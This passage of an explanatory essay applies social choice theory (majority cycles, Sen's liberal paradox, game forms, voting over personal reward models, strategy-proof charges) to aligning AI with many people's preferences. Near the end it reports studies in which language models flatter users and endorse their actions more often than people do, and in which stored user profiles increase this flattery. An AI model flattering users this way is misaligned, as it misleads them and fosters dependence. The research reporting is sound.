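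The academic adviser from the first section ranks three meeting places differently depending on the day. If we pool her choices and fit one set of weights in the two-feature example, her preferences on the three days cancel out and all her weights are zero. The model predicts that she is indifferent between the places, although she has a clear favourite every day. Adding the day to the prompt would solve this, because the features can depend on the prompt.

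A person who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would also get weights of zero, as would someone who is truly indifferent. If the system kept only their fitted weights, more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't separate these three people, but repeating all three questions within one session would. The adviser would give the same consistent ranking each time, the person with cyclic preferences would repeat the cycle, and the indifferent person's answers would vary at random.

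## Decisions that everyone must share

Giving different people different options avoids a majority cycle, but only works when one person's option has little effect on anybody else. A chatbot can explain tax law briefly to one person and at length to another, and neither loses anything. An online forum can't do the same with its rules, because all its members read the same posts. If A, B and C in the running example (40% ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB) are three sets of forum rules, the forum has to choose one, and whichever it chooses, a majority will prefer one particular alternative. A charity allocating one van of donated food and a hospital allocating one kidney face the same problem.

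A reply to one person can also affect others. If a landlord asks a chatbot how to turn away tenants with children, the families bear the consequences even though only the landlord reads the answer.

We can treat a whole allocation, meaning who gets which response, as one option. With three responses and ten people, there are 3^10, or 59,049, allocations. If people care only about their own response, nobody prefers any other allocation to the one that gives each person their favourite. If they also care about what others get, they can disagree about allocations just as they disagree about forum rules.

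### Sen's liberal paradox

Majority voting can seem illiberal because it lets a majority control one person's private life. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from this objection and shows that the problem goes beyond majority voting, because even a very small amount of personal control can conflict with respect for unanimous preferences.

His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

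| | First choice | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |

Sen asks for a rule that turns people's rankings into a social preference. He keeps two of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain (people may hold any rankings) and weak Pareto (society shares any unanimous preference), and adds two more:

- *Minimal liberalism*: at least two people each control at least one pair of options. Whichever of the two options that person prefers, society prefers it too.
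- *Acyclicity*: the social preference never forms a loop.

Lewd decides between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. He would rather read it, so society prefers "Lewd reads" to "nobody reads". Prude has the same choice and would rather not read it, so society prefers "nobody reads" to "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by weak Pareto society does too. These three social preferences form a cycle, even though each man's preferences are transitive. Therefore, no rule can meet all four conditions.

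These conditions are weaker than Arrow's in one respect, because the social preference doesn't have to be a full ranking. The cycle also has a different source from Condorcet's, because majority voting produces no cycle here. When the two men vote on each pair of options, "nobody reads" ties with both other options, and "Prude reads" beats "Lewd reads" by two votes to none. "Lewd reads" is the only option that loses a vote, yet it is the outcome if both men simply exercise their rights.

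### Ways out of the paradox

The conflict depends on preferences about other people's private choices, which economists call *meddlesome*. If Lewd and Prude each cared only about their own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude wouldn't, and neither would object. Sen reasonably suggested that liberty may depend more on people respecting each other's choices than on the voting rule, but a rule can't guarantee that respect.

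Sen's other suggestion was to give up weak Pareto in such cases. Society would then let Lewd read the book, even though both men would prefer Prude to read it. One way to justify this is to ignore the meddlesome part of their preferences, but somebody then has to decide which preferences count as meddlesome. The same problem can arise when people judge chatbot replies to prompts that somebody else wrote, because their judgments may reflect what they want other people to be allowed to read.

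Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should sometimes lose a right that would backfire. Prude can use his right to insist that "nobody reads" is better than "Prude reads". But Lewd will then use his own right and read the book, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude would do better to give up his right, and in Gibbard's system he loses it automatically. Society then prefers "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads" and "Lewd reads" to "nobody reads", so Prude reads the book. Gibbard proved that rights limited in this way never conflict with weak Pareto.

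The drawback is that a person's rights now depend on other people's preferences. Prude ends up reading a book he wanted to throw away, and Lewd gets his first choice because he is willing to do something that Prude hates. A contract in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to would seem fairer, but enforcing it would mean checking what Prude reads at home.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued, also in 1974, that rights shouldn't rank outcomes. People settle the matters under their own control, and society chooses among the possibilities that remain. Later work, which Suzumura traces back to Nozick, describes this with a *game form*, which lists the actions each person may take and the outcome of each combination. A person's right consists of the actions they may take and those that others may not take against them.

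*Individual Rights Revisited* (Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1992) gives an example where this account's answer is more natural than Sen's. Two people each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing the other's preferences.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | both white | both blue | 1 white, 2 blue | 1 blue, 2 white |
| Person 2 | 1 white, 2 blue | 1 blue, 2 white | both white | both blue |

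If both people play safe by avoiding the shirt that could lead to the outcome they like least, both wear white. Person 2 would have preferred to wear blue while person 1 wore white, so Sen's definition counts this outcome as a violation of person 2's right, even though person 2 chose the white shirt freely. If both people instead gambled on getting the outcome they like most, person 1 would still wear white but person 2 would wear blue. The outcome therefore depends on how people approach the choice as well as on their preferences.

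The same table contains a cycle that comes entirely from rights. If both wear white, person 2 would rather switch to blue. Person 1 would then switch to blue to match, person 2 would switch to white, and person 1 would switch back to white. Gibbard had already pointed out this kind of conflict in 1974. If each person controls every choice about their own shirt, Sen's conditions fail even without weak Pareto. A game form avoids the problem because it doesn't need a social preference. People choose their shirts, and whatever results is acceptable.

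One drawback is that free choices can still leave everybody worse off. In another of Gibbard's examples, two neighbours choose the colours of their houses. Each has a favourite colour, but cares more about making the other live with a colour they hate. If they choose freely, each paints their own house in their favourite colour. This violates no one's rights, but both neighbours would prefer each house to be in the colour its owner hates. Yoshihara (2005) surveys later work showing that some game forms meet plausible liberal standards and have an efficient outcome as an equilibrium. Somebody still has to design such a game form and get people to adopt it.

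Game forms also leave out motives. *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) points out that religious freedom stops an employer from firing someone *for being* a Muslim, but not from firing a Muslim employee for other reasons. A list of permitted actions can't express this rule unless it also refers to the reasons for those actions.

### Letting models of people vote

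Rights settle some questions before anybody votes, but the forum still needs rules and the charity still has to decide where to send the van. People can't vote on every delivery, so several researchers have proposed learning a model of each person's preferences and counting the models' predictions as votes.

An early version is *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), by Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues. It uses data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a driverless car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. The system fits a model to each person's choices, for 1.3 million people, then averages the models' parameters and uses the averaged model to decide new dilemmas. Averaging makes decisions fast and rules out cycles, but the result can go against a majority, as in the earlier two-feature example, where the average person ranks B above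 A.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues kept the individual models separate in *WeBuildAI* (2019), a case study of a charity that delivers donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they would choose where a donation should go. For each donation, the models rank the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings into recommendations for the staff. Participants felt that the models represented their views, and the researchers found that the process improved perceived fairness and the distribution of food. These results are encouraging because the study involved real people and real decisions, but it covered only one charity, where most people presumably shared the same broad aim.

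Park and colleagues learn a reward model for each person and combine the scores instead of the rankings, using a family of rules that satisfies six axioms from social choice theory. Scores reflect how strongly people feel, but they are hard to compare between people. An ordinary fit gives larger weights, and therefore larger scores, to a person who answers very consistently. In the two-feature example, suppose this makes the ABC people's scores twice as large as everyone else's. A then has the highest average score, with 0.39 against 0.09 for B, whereas before B led A by 0.09 to 0.04. Nobody's ranking has changed, so the ABC people have gained influence just by answering more consistently.

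### When the voting rule changes the result

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses a "jury" of personal reward models to choose a language model's answer. The language model writes several answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Rankings avoid the problem with scores, since doubling a juror's weights leaves their ranking unchanged. As values change, new people answer a small set of questions and the system adds their models to the jury without relearning the features that all the models share.

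Nobody can survey future generations, so Freedman tested the idea on the past. She simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by giving them different weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority. She chose the weights by hand to reflect how values are thought to have changed. Models trained on these simulated people's comparisons ordered 86–91% of pairs of new answers correctly.

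Juries of 30 then voted on three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times and compared four voting rules. *Instant runoff* repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of those votes to that juror's next choice. The table shows the most common winner when a jury included people from all three centuries, with its share of the 200 draws in brackets.

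| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | answer 6 (55%) | answer 6 (67%) | answer 8 (66%) | answer 8 (66%) |
| Marriage | answer 4 (47%) | answer 4 (41%) | answer 6 (70%) | answer 6 (80%) |
| Witchcraft | answer 3 (63%) | answer 3 (88%) | answer 3 (93%) | answer 3 (81%) |

On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff chose the answer that juries from the 16th century alone preferred, while Borda and Copeland chose the one that juries from the 20th century alone preferred. This is probably because the 16th-century jurors agreed with each other much more than the others did, so they ranked the same answer first. Plurality and instant runoff rely on first places, so they favour a united group. Borda and Copeland also count lower places, which helps a compromise answer.

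The result also depends on which jurors are drawn. Under instant runoff, the most common answer about marriage won in only 41% of mixed juries.

Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors are diverse. All four rules had the same most common winner in seven of the nine cases where the jurors came from one century, compared with one of the three mixed cases. But the 20th-century jurors disagreed with each other almost as much as the mixed jurors did, and the rule made no difference to their most common winner on any question. The two single-century cases where the rule did make a difference both came from the 21st-century juries, whose members agreed more. So the pattern of disagreement seems to matter as well as the amount. With only three questions and simulated people, the experiment can't show how often real decisions would depend on the rule.

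Freedman recommends instant runoff because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the result. But instant runoff can eliminate a Condorcet winner, as it would in Condorcet's own example, where that winner has the fewest first choices.

Freedman doesn't report whether any jury had a cyclic majority, but accurate personal models would reproduce any cycle among the people they represent. A jury of 30 people drawn at random from the running example has a cycle about 76% of the time. The voting rules would then disagree as described earlier, with instant runoff usually choosing A, as plurality does.

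### Keeping the jury up to date

A jury can also become out of date. Freedman proposes keeping only the jurors recruited during the last ω rounds, and proves a limit on how far their preferences can be from those of the current population. She represents each person by the direction of their weights and measures the average distance by which the jurors' directions would have to move to match the population's. This distance is at most the sum of three parts:

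- the average error in the estimated directions
- the error from having a limited number of jurors
- (ω − 1)·δ/2, where δ is the most that the population can change in one round.

If δ is 0.1, keeping five rounds of jurors can add as much as 0.2 to the distance, while keeping only the latest round adds nothing. But a shorter window leaves fewer jurors, which usually increases the sampling error. The bound also applies only to people's preferences, not to the decision. When two answers are nearly tied, even a small difference between the jury and the population can change the winner.

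### People who lie to their models

Lying about their preferences usually gets people a worse response if each person gets their own, but it can help them when everyone must share one decision. Under plurality, A wins the running example with 40% of first places. If the people who rank BCA claimed to rank C first, C would win with 60%, and they would get their second choice instead of their last.

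Suppose a rule always picks one winner without using chance, accepts any rankings, and can choose at least three different options. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, under any such rule, either one person always gets their way or somebody can sometimes gain by lying. Learned models don't remove this incentive, because people can lie in the comparisons that train them. Lying there is riskier because it would affect every later vote, including any where it makes the result worse for the liar, but a well-organised group with one clear aim could still try it.

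Park and colleagues design a system to make honest reporting each person's best strategy. Each person gives a probability to every answer, showing how much they like it, instead of picking just one. The system combines these *probabilistic opinions* and charges people according to what they report. Park and colleagues assume that people want the combined opinion to be close to their own and the charge to be low.

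A simple version shows how a charge can work. Suppose three people think answer X should get 60%, 30% and 30%, and the system takes the average, 40%. The person who said 60% could claim 100% and raise the average to 53%, which is closer to what they want. To prevent this, we can charge each person for the harm their report does to the others. If we measure harm by squared distance, the results for the first person are:

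| Report | Average | Own loss | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 40% | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 100% | 53% | 0.004 | 0.109 | 0.113 |

Exaggerating gets this person closer to their preferred result, but the higher charge outweighs the gain. The charge makes each person's interest match the group's, so honesty is best whatever the others report. Auctions use the same idea to get people to bid what an item is worth to them.

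This approach suits paid annotators, since the charge could come out of their fee. It would be harder to charge the public for giving their opinion. A fixed charge also matters less to rich people than to poor people. A group can sometimes gain by lying together even when no individual can gain by lying alone. The incentives could also fail if people care about something other than the combined opinion, such as being seen to support a cause.

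### Why limit personalisation

Personalisation avoids voting and its incentives to lie, but Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argue for limits on it in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024). They accept that personalised models can be more useful and can serve people whom a standard model serves badly. But such models could also reinforce users' biases, encourage dependence, collect private information and divide society into groups that rarely meet opposing views. Some users will also want help harming other people, and a system that only learns what they like would provide it.

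People may prefer responses that mislead them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. A system trained on their ratings would therefore learn to flatter them.

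Cheng and colleagues tested flattery but not personalisation. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied the link between the two in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Models often agreed with users more when given information about them, and a stored user profile had the largest effect. This is a more direct reason for concern about personalisation, although the sample was small and the effect's size varied between models.

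The evidence on political persuasion gives less reason to worry about personalisation itself. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found, in experiments with nearly 77,000 people, that tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference than training or prompting the model to be persuasive. Limiting only personalisation would therefore leave most of the model's persuasive power in place.

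None of these experiments tested whether a personalised system narrows what people read over several months, so the risk is plausible but largely unmeasured. The evidence is better for the loss of safety and reasoning that Dong and colleagues found in personalised reward models.

### Why a single answer isn't neutral

Limiting personalisation gives more people the same answer, which somebody has to choose. Halpern and colleagues explain that training on a single reward settles the trade-offs between competing values while hiding how it settled them. A single answer can also limit what people learn. In the college admissions example, a personalised chatbot would tell low-income students about Pell Grants, which the pooled chatbot leaves out.

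Freedman adds that a shared answer can preserve the values of the time that produced it. She asks us to imagine that researchers had built AI in 1956 and trained it on the values of that period. If people had used it as widely as they use language models now, it could have held back later changes in moral views. Personalisation offers some protection because a minority can get responses that fit its own values before those values become popular. But it could also preserve old values by continuing to give people what they liked years ago.

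These arguments apply to different parts of a response. A person's taste in length, tone or examples rarely affects anyone else, so a shared answer would impose the majority's taste for little benefit. Instructions for harming someone affect the victim whatever the user prefers. Some cases, such as political advice, are harder because each reply mainly affects its reader, but millions of similar replies could affect an election.

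### Who sets the limits

Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control. Governments set limits that apply to everybody, companies can add their own restrictions, and users personalise the model within what remains. This reverses the order in Nozick's account of rights, because the collective decides first and individuals choose among the remaining options. The proposal clearly limits what each person can choose, but it doesn't determine how governments and companies should decide on their restrictions.

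A developer could write down principles for the model to follow, as in the training method constitutional AI. Halpern and colleagues point out that people also disagree about the principles and about what to do when those principles conflict.

A vote on the limits can therefore be cyclic too. Suppose A means no limits, B means moderate limits set by companies and C means strict limits set by law. People who rank ABC want as few limits as possible. Those who rank BCA want moderate limits, but fear having none and would choose strict laws over that. Those who rank CAB want strict laws, but would rather have no limits than let companies decide. With the shares in the running example, whichever policy is in place, a majority would vote to replace it with one of the others.

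One remedy is to require more than a two-thirds majority to change the current policy. Three options can't form a cycle in which every majority exceeds two thirds, so the changes must eventually stop. In the running example, only the 75% majority that prefers moderate to strict limits is large enough to change the policy. If the policy started with no limits or with moderate ones, it would stay there, even though most people prefer a different policy in each case. Whoever set the starting policy would therefore strongly influence the result. More options require a higher threshold, such as 90% for ten options.

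If the limits vary only in strictness and people's preferences about them are single-peaked, simple majority voting works. Limits on several topics at once usually can't be ordered along a single line. A government could hold a separate vote on each topic, but this ignores that some people's views on one topic depend on what is decided about another.

Whoever runs the vote also has to decide who votes. In *WeBuildAI*, participants helped decide how much weight each group's votes would have. Freedman warns that choices about the jury, the questions and the voting rule affect whose values count, and that a process can look democratic while producing unrepresentative results. Publishing these choices before the vote would at least make it harder to pick a rule because it favours a particular outcome.
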